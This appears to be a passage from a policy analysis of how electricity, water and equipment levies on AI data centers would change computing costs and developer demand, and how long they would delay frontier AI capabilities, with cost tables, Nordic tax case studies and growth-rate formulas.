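| Buildings, cooling and power equipment, land, maintenance, staff and existing taxes | about $1.9 billion | about 18% |
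| Electricity | $731 million | 7% |
| Water | about $9 million | 0.1% |

The first two rows are rough estimates. Epoch AI's total for its original site is about $13 billion a year if the computers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Only the yearly cost of the computers and network gear depends on how long they last, so the gap between the totals can be used to estimate that cost. Allowing for rounding, it is at least 70% of the main estimate, and the table uses 75%.

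Staffing is a very small expense, and the brokerage Bernstein treats it as negligible, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Its figure of eight to ten people for a 20-gigawatt complex is hard to believe, but even 1,000 employees at $150,000 each would add only 1.4% to the cost of the example site.

Bernstein estimates that electricity for a gigawatt costs about $1.3 billion, nearly twice the example's figure, because it uses a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity would be about 12% of the site's total cost. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also describes energy costs as small compared with hardware costs, and expects that companies that can afford the chips can also pay for the power.

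Electricity's share of the total cost depends more on the lifetime of the chips than on most other assumptions. It rises to 8.4% if the computers last seven years, because their cost is spread over more years, and falls to 4.5% if they last three. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that AI chips operate for five years on average, with a range of four to five and a half, which would put electricity at roughly 6% to 7.5%. A developer that insists on the newest chips may be nearer the low end, unless it can sell or reuse the old ones.

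Chip prices have a similar effect. Electricity would be about 11% of the total if the computers and network gear cost half as much and used the same power, and 4% if they cost twice as much. An electricity levy therefore adds proportionally more to the cost of computing when chips get cheaper per watt.

### Levies from 1 to 60 cents

Each cent of levy per kilowatt-hour costs the example site $88 million a year. The last column of the table shows the result if the computers last three years (the lower figure) or seven (the higher).

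| Levy per kilowatt-hour | Rise in the price of power | Added cost per year | Rise in the cost of computing | Range for chip lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 12% | $88 million | 0.8% | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| 1.1 cents (Virginia's rate) | 13% | $96 million | 0.9% | 0.6% to 1.1% |
| 7 cents | 84% | $613 million | 5.8% | 3.8% to 7.1% |
| 30 cents | 360% | $2.6 billion | 25% | 16% to 30% |
| 60 cents | 720% | $5.3 billion | 50% | 33% to 61% |

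The tax that the Virginia General Assembly passed adds less than 1% to the cost of computing, before any refund. Doubling the cost would require a levy of about $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, more than a hundred times Virginia's rate.

Ordinary changes in hardware costs can affect the cost of computing more than most of these levies would. An earlier version of Epoch AI's model, based on Nvidia's older H100 chips, put the yearly cost at $10.8 million per megawatt, while the newer version puts it at $8.5 million, about a fifth less. The two versions also assume different site sizes and some different prices, so the difference doesn't show exactly how fast costs are falling. Still, a 30-cent levy would only raise the newer figure to about $10.6 million, slightly below the earlier one.

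These are costs to the data center's owner, and a developer that rents computing also pays the owner's profit. If a cloud company charges 30% more than its costs and adds a 7-cent levy to the bill without marking it up, the developer's price rises by 4.5%, compared with a 5.8% rise in the company's costs.

The levy may also add proportionally more to the cost of training than to the cost of serving customers (inference). Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers used for training run at 80% of capacity on average, and that those used for inference will run at 20% in 2030. An idle server draws 20% of its rated power. If power use rises linearly with load, a training server draws 84% of its rated power and an inference server 36%. If other costs match Epoch AI's figures, electricity would then be about 8% of the cost of training and just under 4% of the cost of inference.

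This is a reason to tax electricity if the goal is to slow development, but it depends on uncertain assumptions. In another of Smith and colleagues' scenarios, inference servers are busier and also draw more power when idle, which would raise electricity to about 5% of the cost of inference. The levy would also probably raise the cost of experiments by a smaller percentage than the cost of final training runs, because experiments keep chips less busy.

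### How much water data centers use

Published figures for data centers' water use can differ by a factor of ten because they measure different things. Withdrawal is all the water a data center takes from its supply. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because the water evaporates. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, while other users of public water consume about 12% of theirs on average.

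Power plants also consume water to make the electricity that data centers use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) estimates that American data centers consumed 66 billion liters of water (about 17 billion gallons) on site in 2023, and that power plants consumed nearly 800 billion liters, about twelve times as much, to supply them with electricity. The power plants' share comes to 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour, including evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. This estimate uses the mix of power plants on each local grid, so it could be wrong for a data center that generates its own electricity.

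Forecasts of water use in 2028 are especially confusing. A column in the Taipei Times says American data centers could use 74 billion gallons a year by then, a figure it attributes to Lawrence Berkeley. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), which calls for a halt to new data centers, says they could use up to 720 billion gallons a year "just to cool AI servers".

The lower number is consistent with Lawrence Berkeley's forecast that data centers would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, cites an estimate that on-site water consumption will average 0.45 to 0.48 liters per kilowatt-hour by 2028, up from 0.36 in 2023. Multiplying the high ends of the two ranges gives 278 billion liters, or 74 billion gallons.

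If the higher number were all cooling water, data centers would have to consume about 4.7 liters on site per kilowatt-hour, ten times the average that EPRI cites. Power plants would consume nearly that much, about 690 billion gallons to supply 580 terawatt-hours at Lawrence Berkeley's 2023 rate of 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour. So Food & Water Watch probably described a figure that is mainly water for power plants as if it were all for cooling servers.

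| Data centers' electricity use | Consumed on site | Consumed at power plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: 176 terawatt-hours | 17 billion gallons | 210 billion gallons |
| 2028, low forecast: 325 terawatt-hours | 39 billion gallons | 390 billion gallons |
| 2028, updated forecast: 464 terawatt-hours | 55 to 59 billion gallons | 550 billion gallons |
| 2028, high forecast: 580 terawatt-hours | 74 billion gallons | 690 billion gallons |

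The updated forecast is the main case that Smith and colleagues, also at Lawrence Berkeley, published in June 2026. The 2028 water figures are each electricity forecast multiplied by the rates above. The power-plant figures would be too high if more of the electricity came from wind and solar, which need very little water.

Lawrence Berkeley forecasts that hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that the biggest technology companies run, will use 60 to 124 billion liters (16 to 33 billion gallons) of water on site in 2028. This forecast excludes the many data centers that rent space to other companies. Han and colleagues expect all American data centers to consume 60 to 110 billion gallons on site in 2030 if they keep using water at the 2024 rate. That would be 4% to 7% of all the water that users of American public systems consume.

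### What a water levy would cost

At 0.48 liters per kilowatt-hour, the example site would consume 4.2 billion liters (1.11 billion gallons) of water a year. To evaporate that much, it would have to withdraw about 1.48 billion gallons. Food & Water Watch reports that under a 2019 deal with Mesa, Arizona, Google paid $6.08 per thousand gallons, while residents paid $10.80. At Google's price, the water withdrawn would cost about $9 million a year.

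| Levy per thousand gallons withdrawn | Added cost per year | Rise in the cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| $6.08 (doubles Google's price in Mesa) | $9 million | 0.09% |
| $60.80 | $90 million | 0.9% |
| $608 | $900 million | 8.6% |

A levy ten times as high as the price Google paid for water would add about as much to the cost of computing as Virginia's electricity tax does. Some sites use far more water than average, and EPRI cites reports of up to 9 liters per kilowatt-hour. Even if the example site used that much, its water bill would be only 1.6% of its cost.

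A government could also charge power plants for the water they consume. If the plants paid $6.08 per thousand gallons, including for water that evaporates from reservoirs, and passed on the whole amount, the example site would pay another $64 million a year. That would add 0.6% to its costs, less than an electricity levy of 1 cent would add.

Water can still delay a data center, because the local system may be unable to supply enough on hot days. Han and colleagues find that data centers' highest daily use is often six times their average, and some planned sites could need 8 million gallons in a day. Newton County, Georgia, didn't have enough water to meet a data center's request for 6 million gallons a day. A data center in Indiana may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when it is due to get its full allocation of 8 million gallons.

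Expanding a water system costs little compared with building a large data center. Han and colleagues' estimates imply that each million gallons of daily capacity is worth $10 million to $40 million, or $80 million to $320 million for 8 million gallons. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site, which needs roughly a gigawatt of power, costs $32 billion to build and equip. The extra water capacity would add 1% or less to that, but a developer might still have to wait years for the pipes and treatment plants.

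### Trading water for electricity

Modern AI data centers usually carry heat away from the chips in closed loops of liquid, then release it outdoors through evaporative or dry cooling. In evaporative cooling, a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat into a separate loop of water, some of which evaporates in a tower. In dry cooling, the chiller moves the heat into outdoor coils, and fans blow air over them. Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather.

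A company that advertises "closed-loop cooling" may use very little water or a lot, depending on how it gets rid of the heat. Food & Water Watch says some closed-loop systems lose a quarter of their water every month.

Evaporative cooling would reduce electricity demand at one technology company's planned data centers in Louisiana by 25% to 35% during the summer peak, according to a source that Han and colleagues quote. By those figures, dry cooling would need a third to a half more power than evaporative cooling when the grid is most strained. The difference over a whole year should be smaller, since dry cooling works better in cool weather.

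If dry cooling raised the example site's yearly electricity use by 10%, the extra power would cost $73 million and the operator would save only $9 million on water. The operator would therefore choose evaporative cooling if it could get the water. A levy of $50 per thousand gallons would raise the cost of that water to $83 million, making dry cooling cheaper if the equipment for each cost about the same.

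The operator would switch and owe no levy, so the government would collect nothing. The operator's total costs would rise by about 0.6%, and the site would use another 876 million kilowatt-hours of electricity to do the same computing. At 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour, power plants would consume another 1.05 billion gallons of water to generate that electricity, almost as much as the 1.11 billion gallons saved at the site. The levy might still help a dry county whose electricity comes from somewhere wetter, but it would save very little water overall.

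An electricity levy has the opposite effect. A levy of 7 cents would raise the cost of the extra power for dry cooling from $73 million to $134 million, giving operators another reason to cool by evaporating water instead. A government that wanted to discourage the use of both water and electricity could tax them together, but it would have to set the two rates carefully to keep operators from saving one by using more of the other.

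The choice of cooling can matter more when a site can't get more power. If its grid connection is limited to 1 gigawatt and dry cooling needs 10% more electricity for each chip, the operator can run about 9% fewer chips. A water levy that led the operator to switch to dry cooling would then reduce computing at that site by much more than its direct cost alone would. But operators would try hard to avoid this, because idle chips are far more expensive than water.

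### Taxing chips or computing instead

A levy on chips or on computing itself would apply to most of the cost. The next table shows how high each kind of levy would have to be to make computing at the example site 10% more expensive, if the operator didn't change how it uses power or water.

| Levy on | Rate needed |
|---|---|
| Water | About $710 per thousand gallons, or 117 times Google's price in Mesa |
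| Electricity | 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 144% of the price |
| Computers and networking | About 13% of the purchase price |
| All spending on computing | 10% |

Ramzanali lists taxes on computer equipment and tariffs on AI chips separately from taxes on data centers. Epoch AI's model includes no sales tax on servers because most states exempt them. A 6% sales tax would raise the cost of computing at the example site by about 4.5%. An electricity levy would have to be 5.4 cents, nearly five times Virginia's rate, to raise it as much. Repealing the exemption could therefore slow computing more than a new tax on power, even if the legislature only wanted revenue.

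The seller might absorb part of a chip tax, though. Bernstein calculates that a company could buy nearly 19% more racks of servers for the same money if the chips came from suppliers with profit margins of around 50%. This implies that the sellers of today's leading chips have higher margins and could afford to cut their prices. They would have little reason to do so while customers wanted more chips than factories could make.

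If a new chip does twice as much computing with the same power, an electricity levy adds half as much to the cost of each operation. The amount added by a percentage tax on spending doesn't fall when chips use less power, but it falls when computing gets cheaper. A fixed charge per operation avoids both problems, although it becomes a larger share of the cost as computing gets cheaper.

A comparison of the United States and China also suggests that hardware affects the cost of computing more than the price of electricity does. The United States is commonly thought to have better chips, and China cheaper electricity. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that American data centers are much more cost-efficient, but that the gap would be smaller if China had unrestricted access to Nvidia's H200 chip.

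## How much less computing developers would buy

Once a levy has made computing more expensive, its effect depends on how much less of it developers buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. For larger price changes, a common formula is

$$\frac{Q_1}{Q_0}=\left(\frac{P_1}{P_0}\right)^{-e},$$

where *P* is the price of computing, *Q* is the amount developers buy, and *e* is the elasticity. The numbers 0 and 1 mean before and after the levy. If *e* is 1, a developer spends the same sum whatever the price. If it is 0.5, the developer gives up less computing and spends more in total.

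The table applies the formula to the example site from the cost estimates, assuming that the operator passes on the whole levy and that each unit of computing still takes the same amount of electricity.

| Levy per kilowatt-hour | Rise in the cost of computing | Fall in purchases if *e* = 0.5 | If *e* = 1 | If *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 cents (Virginia's rate) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
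| 7 cents | 5.8% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 11% |
| 30 cents | 25% | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 60 cents | 50% | 18% | 33% | 56% |

No one seems to have published a measurement of *e* for a frontier developer. The available evidence is about electricity users in general, data centers in particular countries, and what companies have paid to get power sooner.

### Chips already running and sites not yet built

A company that owns chips has already paid most of their cost, so it keeps running them as long as they earn more than they cost to run. If the example site just covers its yearly cost of $10.5 billion, it earns about $1.20 for every kilowatt-hour it uses. Even if closing saved both the electricity bill and the $1.9 billion a year spent on buildings, maintenance, staff and similar costs, the owner would lose money by closing unless the levy reached about 90 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 80 times Virginia's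 rate. This overstates the savings from closing, because the owner can't get back the money it spent on the buildings.

If an old chip does a fifth as much computing per kilowatt-hour as a new one, it earns about 24 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses, and a levy of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour on top of the price of power would make it not worth running. A levy would therefore tend to retire old chips first, but frontier developers do most of their work on new ones.

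A company can still avoid every cost of a site that it has only planned. A 7-cent levy would stop projects whose expected profit is less than 5.8% of their cost, and developers would go ahead with the rest. But cancelling projects takes time to reduce the supply of computing. NVE, Norway's energy regulator, assumes in *Metode for framskriving av strømforbruk i datasentre* (2026) that a project takes five years on average to get from a reserved grid connection to its first finished building, and that an AI site takes another three to reach full operation. Even if American developers build much faster, a levy would have little effect on the computing available for the next model or two.

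### What studies of electricity users can show

Ordinary electricity use also responds more to price in the long run than in the short run. In *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive*, Kudela, Havranek and colleagues (2026) collected 4,720 estimates of elasticity from 462 studies, with data going back to 1934. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger effects, they put the elasticity at 0.16 within about a year and 0.38 in the long run, when people have had time to replace buildings and appliances. The studies with the best designs, such as randomized experiments, give only 0.09 in the short run, but there are just eight of them. Responsiveness has not risen over nine decades, despite better meters and automation.

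These figures cover all kinds of users, including households, and they measure electricity rather than computing. The two are related by a standard result about inputs:

$$e_{\text{electricity}} = s\,e_{\text{computing}} + (1-s)\,\sigma,$$

where *s* is electricity's share of the cost of computing and *σ* measures how easily operators can replace electricity with better equipment. Take *s* as 7% and suppose that data centers respond like the average user, with a long-run elasticity of 0.38. If developers' elasticity for computing is 1, less computing accounts for only 0.07 of the 0.38. The remaining 0.31 comes from doing the same computing with less power.

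A tax could noticeably reduce data centers' electricity use and still barely slow AI. A government could also underestimate the effect of a tax on chips if it judged by how developers respond to electricity prices, since a developer that ignores its power bill because the bill is small might respond strongly to a chip tax.

### Nordic electricity taxes

Sweden, Norway and Finland each gave data centers a low electricity tax and later removed it, which is the closest thing to a real test of how such taxes affect demand for computing. The changes were larger than Virginia's new tax. Sweden's discount was worth about 3 eurocents per kilowatt-hour when it began in 2017, enough to halve the price of power. A tax of that size would raise the cost of computing at the example site by roughly 3%.

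*Assessing the welfare effects of electricity tax exemptions in general equilibrium* (Johansson, Kriström and Falck, 2023) is the most careful study of the Swedish discount. Using yearly figures for the information-technology sector from 2009 to 2020, it estimates that a 1% higher tax goes with 0.05% to 0.13% less electricity use. The discount cut the tax by more than 98%, so these estimates, taken literally, imply that it raised the sector's electricity use by between a quarter and two thirds. Since the price with tax fell by about half, the implied price elasticity is roughly 0.3 to 0.75. That is not especially low, although the paper describes the response as low.

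Neither reading deserves much confidence. The estimates use at most twelve yearly observations, and the authors warn that the correlation could be spurious. They also compared companies that got the discount with companies whose applications the tax agency rejected. Those with the discount used about 9,800 megawatt-hours more a year, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the two groups weren't very similar. For example, the agency had approved every applicant with an American parent company, so the rejected group included none.

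The data also end in 2020, three years before Sweden withdrew the discount. Evidence from after the withdrawal comes mostly from announcements. In June 2025 Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, planned to spend up to $9.9 billion on an AI data center in Sweden, according to Reuters' *Brookfield plans $10 billion AI data centre in Sweden* (2025). But the trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres blames a slower market on Sweden's reduced incentives, and RISE, a Swedish research institute, thinks the tax changes hurt the country's reputation for political stability. Sweden could attract some very large projects and still lose others.

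Norway has better figures on electricity use. In 2018 data centers above half a megawatt paid an electricity tax of 0.48 øre per kilowatt-hour instead of the full 16.58, according to CoinDesk's *Norway Ends Power Tax Subsidy for Bitcoin Miners*. The discount was worth about 1.9 American cents per kilowatt-hour. Parliament voted that December to charge cryptocurrency miners the full rate. Computer Weekly's *Norway's datacentre builders focus on energy efficiency* reports that the government ended the discount for all data centers in 2023 because it could not legally distinguish miners from the others.

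Electricity use by Norwegian data centres then almost doubled, from 822 gigawatt-hours in 2022 to 1,613 in 2024, according to meter readings in *Strømforbruk i norske datasentre* (Lie, Sannes and Hammer-Dybvad, 2025). It reached 3,300 in 2025, according to NVE, though a general cut in the electricity tax took effect during that year. The tax rise did not stop the growth, but it may have slowed it. Nobody knows how fast use would have grown at the old rate, and a single large site, such as the one built for TikTok that opened in 2024, can change the national total. The meter readings also don't distinguish AI from cryptocurrency mining, so miners could have left while other companies took their place.

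Finland shows why companies' warnings are weak evidence. The government proposed raising data centers' tax rate from 0.05 to 2.24 eurocents per kilowatt-hour. In April 2025 Energiateollisuus, the energy industry's association, said the threat of a higher tax had already halted investments. Capacity reported that the trading firm XTX had put its investment plans under review, and *Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax* (Kavanagh, 2025) reported that Google had stopped expanding in the country. Parliament passed the law anyway, and the low rate ended in June 2026.

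Google has since announced that it will spend at least €13 billion on AI infrastructure in Finland over two years, its largest investment in Europe, according to Reuters' *Finland risks strained power supply after Google AI deal, opposition warns*. It may have counted on a tax credit that the government had planned as partial compensation but dropped in September 2026. Finance Minister Riikka Purra said Finland's appeal to investors did not depend on tax subsidies (Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026)). She has an interest in saying so, and Google had an interest in threatening to leave while the bill was still undecided, so the first years of actual spending will be better evidence than either statement.

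All three countries are small parts of a large market, so national figures can overstate how much less computing frontier AI developers would buy in total. If a company cancels a site in Finland and builds it in Spain instead, Finnish electricity use falls but the developer has just as much computing.

### State sales-tax exemptions

State sales taxes in the US provide a similar test with a larger charge, since a 6% tax on equipment adds about 4.5% to the example site's costs. Truthout reported in early 2026 that at least 37 states offer data centers some tax incentive, and that sales-tax exemptions are the most common. Legislators in Maryland, Georgia, Arizona and Michigan have introduced bills to repeal or halt theirs.

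Researchers could estimate how exemptions affect construction by comparing states that repeal one with similar states that keep one, but most of the repeals are still only proposals. The revenue that states lose to exemptions is a poor measure of this effect. Georgia expected to lose at least $2.5 billion in one year, 664% more than it had previously estimated, according to the watchdog group Good Jobs First. The increase reflects far more eligible purchases than the state had expected, but many of the companies might have bought the same equipment without the exemption.

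According to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), states with lower average electricity prices added more data-center capacity. This correlation may have other causes, since states with cheap electricity may also have more land or spare grid capacity. Even if price was the cause, it affected where companies built and not necessarily how much they built. State incentives also partly cancel out when nearly every state offers them, so repealing them in one state would probably move more construction than repealing them in every state would prevent.

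### What developers would pay to avoid waiting

Many companies plan to build gas plants at their data centers, which suggests that they value speed far more than cheap power.

Anthropic's costs and margins in the first half of 2026 imply revenue of about $16 billion, or $1.80 for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, the example site would support almost $1.6 billion of revenue a month and cost about $875 million a month. A month's delay would therefore cost the developer roughly $700 million, more than the $613 million it would pay in a year under a 7-cent levy.

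If turbines or fuel cells let the site open six months before its grid connection is ready, the developer would gain about $4.2 billion. It could pay 9.6 cents per kilowatt-hour above the grid price for five years before using up that gain. That premium is more than the 8.34 cents the example site now pays for power.

This calculation uses Anthropic's average revenue, and the next site may well earn less. A site earning half the average wouldn't cover its costs, so the developer would be better off waiting. But if the chips have already arrived, waiting is expensive too, because the computers cost about $660 million a month whether or not they have power. A levy of several cents would probably not stop the most valuable sites, but it is much harder to tell how many of the weaker ones it would stop.

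Power has already become more expensive without such a tax. In PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, wholesale power costs rose 76% in early 2026, according to *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?*, a blog post by computeheatrate. The price PJM pays power plants to be available also reached its cap of $333 per megawatt-day in consecutive auctions. For a customer with a constant load, that comes to about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than Virginia's tax. Even so, data centers accounted for most of PJM's forecast growth in peak demand.

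Investment kept rising too, and the largest technology companies planned up to $828 billion of capital spending for 2026. The boom shows that price increases of a cent or two are small compared with everything else that affects demand. But developers could still be responding to price. If higher profits from AI double demand, purchases will rise even if a higher price has cut them by a tenth.

### When chips or power are already scarce

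The elasticity in the first table assumes that sellers can supply as much computing as developers want at the going price. If factories are already making as many chips as they can, a tax may change who gets the money without changing the number of chips.

Suppose a manufacturer can make 5 million accelerators this year for $15,000 each, and $40,000 is the highest price at which it can sell them all. A levy adds $4,000 to the cost of running each chip over its life. Buyers will now pay only $36,000, so the manufacturer cuts its price to that. It still sells all 5 million, because it makes $21,000 on each. The levy reduces the manufacturer's profit, but developers get the same number of chips at the same total cost.

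The $40,000 price may instead have been too low to match demand to supply, leaving buyers on a waiting list. The manufacturer then doesn't need to cut its price. Developers pay the levy themselves and the waiting list gets shorter, but the manufacturer still sells every chip it makes. Developers have less money left for other things, which might slow them a little.

In both cases the levy reduces the number of chips only once it is large enough to eliminate the waiting list and the manufacturer's profit. Lower profits could discourage the manufacturer from adding factories, so the effect might be greater after several years. The argument applies to the world as a whole, but a single country that taxed its own data centers might get fewer of the chips.

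A shortage of grid connections has much the same effect, because if a levy persuaded one company to give up its place, another could take it. According to the Norwegian government's *A data centre industry for a greener future*, the grid operator had reserved 2,691 megawatts for new data centers, and projects needing another 4,390 megawatts were waiting. By March 2026 the reserved amount had grown to 3,500 megawatts, enough for more than six times the electricity that Norwegian data centers used in 2025. NVE, Norway's energy directorate, reports few cancellations so far, but its forecast allows for many because companies abandoned many similar plans after 2019.

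Electricity is a cryptocurrency miner's main running cost, so a tax of a few cents per kilowatt-hour can make mining unprofitable. The same tax would have little effect on an AI site that earns more than a dollar per kilowatt-hour. Where power is scarce, a frontier developer might well take the power that miners stop using, so a flat electricity tax could leave total use unchanged and increase the share that goes to AI.

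### Developers that are short of money

The main reason to expect a stronger response is that Anthropic and OpenAI spend more than they earn and depend on investors for the difference. If investors give a developer a fixed sum for computing, its elasticity of demand is exactly 1, and a 7-cent levy cuts its purchases by 5.5%. The cut would be larger if the levy made investors doubt that the next site would be profitable, or if they feared that the government would soon raise the rate. It would be smaller if investors supplied the extra money because they saw computing as essential to winning the market.

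Companies that rent out computing or run open-weight models for customers have less room to absorb the levy. If one has sales of $1 billion and costs of $950 million, a 5.8% rise in costs adds $55 million and turns a $50 million profit into a $5 million loss. If all its competitors pay the same levy, it can probably raise its prices. If its customers have a cheaper alternative, such as a large company that can absorb the levy, it may have to close. Anthropic has much wider margins and could absorb the levy for quite a while.

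In 2018, Sweden's tax agency ruled that only the company controlling the equipment could claim a discount on electricity tax, so Swedish firms that rented space to other companies lost it. Computer Weekly's *Tax changes lead to review of Sweden’s datacentre development* reports that several of these firms filed for bankruptcy, while Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft kept the discount and went on expanding. The ruling was harsher on small firms than a general levy would be, because they paid a tax that their largest competitors did not. The number of small data centers in Sweden also seems to have been falling already. Still, the case is a reason to expect that smaller companies would give up computing before frontier developers did. If the smaller companies closed, the leading developers could afford to buy their chips, buildings and grid connections.

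### Efficient chips, better cooling and rebound

Operators can also respond to an electricity levy by using less power for the same work. NVE notes that some old data centers use more than twice as much electricity as their computers need, because of cooling and other overheads. Reducing that overhead to the 14% assumed for the example site would cut such a center's electricity use by over 40%. A frontier developer's newest sites could save much less. Eliminating the example site's overhead entirely would cut its electricity use by only about 12%.

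More efficient chips have a larger effect on electricity use. Suppose a new chip costs the same as the old one and does as much computing with half the electricity. If electricity was 7% of the cost of computing, the total cost falls by 3.5%. With an elasticity of 1, developers then buy about 3.6% more computing and use 48% less electricity. Economists call the extra computing a rebound. It is small here because electricity was a small part of the cost.

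The rebound is much larger when a chip does twice as much computing for the same price and power, because computing then costs half as much. With an elasticity of 1, developers buy twice as much computing and use as much electricity as before. With an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as much and their electricity use doubles. An electricity levy gives chip designers little extra incentive to make this kind of improvement, since they already have a strong one.

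At a site that can't get more power, even a chip that only saves electricity can greatly increase computing. If the site has 1 gigawatt and each new chip uses half as much power as the old one, the operator can install twice as many chips and do twice the computing, provided it can buy them. An electricity tax that sped up the switch to such chips would then increase computing at that site without changing the amount of electricity taxed.

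## How far less computing would delay new capabilities

Frontier developers' computing grows so fast that a few weeks of growth can make up for a small cut. Suppose a developer's computing triples every year and a levy takes away 6% of it. The developer then reaches each amount of computing about three weeks later than it would have without the levy. If computing grows by a factor *g* each year and the levy leaves a fraction *f* of it, then

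$$\text{delay in years}=\frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln g}.$$

If computing triples every year, a levy has to take away two thirds of it to cause a one-year delay.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the actual growth rates. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. The world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The table applies both rates to the example site's levies, assuming an elasticity of 1.

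| Levy per kilowatt-hour | Fall in computing | Delay if computing grows 3.3 times a year | Delay if it grows 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 cents (Virginia's rate) | 0.9% | 3 days | 2 days |
| 7 cents | 5.5% | 17 days | 14 days |
| 30 cents | 20% | 68 days | 54 days |
| 60 cents | 33% | 124 days | 98 days |

An elasticity of 2 would double these delays, and an elasticity of 0.5 would halve them. At the slower growth rate, a one-year delay would require a 70% cut in computing, and so a levy of about $2.70 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 250 times Virginia's. Delays would be longer if growth slowed for other reasons, such as a shortage of power or money. If computing only doubled each year, the 7-cent levy would delay new capabilities by 30 days.

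Few users would notice the difference a 7-cent levy makes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 5.5% cut in training compute lowers a model's score by about 0.4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

### A constant levy delays everything once

A constant levy means a developer reaches each amount of computing later, but it doesn't reduce the growth rate. Under the 7-cent levy, a developer waits an extra 17 days for the computing it would have had in January 2028. The delay is still 17 days for the computing it would have had in January 2031, provided the levy still adds 5.8% to the cost.

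To slow the growth of computing from a factor of 3.3 a year to a factor of 3, a levy would have to make computing 10% more expensive in the first year, 21% in the second and 61% by the fifth. At the example site, an electricity levy would have to rise from 12 cents to 73 cents per kilowatt-hour over those five years, and even faster as chips did more computing with the same power. After five years, developers would be about five months behind where they would have been without the levy.

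A constant levy could slow growth if developers paid for new computing out of their revenue. Suppose each unit of computing earns enough in a year to buy another 2.3 units, so the total grows 3.3-fold a year. If a levy makes computing 5.8% more expensive, the same revenue buys 2.17 units and the total grows 3.17-fold. After five years the developer has 18% less computing than it would have had without the levy, which puts it two months behind, compared with 17 days if the levy had not slowed growth.

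Cunningham and colleagues include this loop between revenue and computing in one of their models, but the loop matters less while developers rely mostly on outside investors for money.

### What developers would cut first

A developer with less computing can protect its research by making larger cuts elsewhere. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, free access to Claude accounted for about 7% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could therefore absorb a 5.5% cut by ending about three quarters of its free access, without cutting research. It would lose some potential paying customers, but it could still release its next model on time.

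Research would be harder to protect from a large cut in computing. Paying and free users together took about a third of Anthropic's compute, so if a 60-cent levy reduced the total by a third, the company would have to cut research or stop serving almost all its users.

Even then, the next model might not be late. Final training runs take only about a tenth of research computing, so a developer could complete the planned run and do fewer experiments. Later models would be delayed, because they depend on methods those experiments would have found.

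### Better methods shorten the delay

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers often multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the methods and call the result effective compute. If methods improve by a factor *a* each year whatever the levy does, the delay becomes

$$\text{delay in years}=\frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln g+\ln a}.$$

Estimates of *a* differ enormously. A widely used estimate of about 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its range of uncertainty as 1.5 to 64.

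Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then measured how much extra compute helps by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the methods and data were the same. Frontier models had improved faster than their extra compute could explain, and they attributed the rest to better methods. Their estimate ranged from 1 to 50, depending on which family they used.

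MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, examined models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracked the smallest amount of compute that had reached each of a series of capability levels. That amount fell 16-fold a year at the median level and 60-fold a year in a weighted average. But these figures measure how quickly others can catch up with an existing model. A developer can do this with little compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation doesn't help the leader nearly as much, because there is no better model to copy.

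All these estimates rely on limited data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that compute efficiency improves more than 200 million times a year. Epoch AI's best guess, including later stages of training, is 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Delay from a 7-cent levy | Delay from a 60-cent levy | Cut needed for a one-year delay |
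|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 days | 124 days | 70% |
| 3 times | 9 days | 65 days | 90% |
| 6 times | 7 days | 50 days | 95% |
| 10 times | 6 days | 42 days | 97% |
| 16 times | 5 days | 37 days | 98% |
| 60 times | 4 days | 28 days | 99.5% |

The table uses the 3.3-fold growth rate for computing. The last two rows are more relevant to companies that follow the frontier than to those that lead it.

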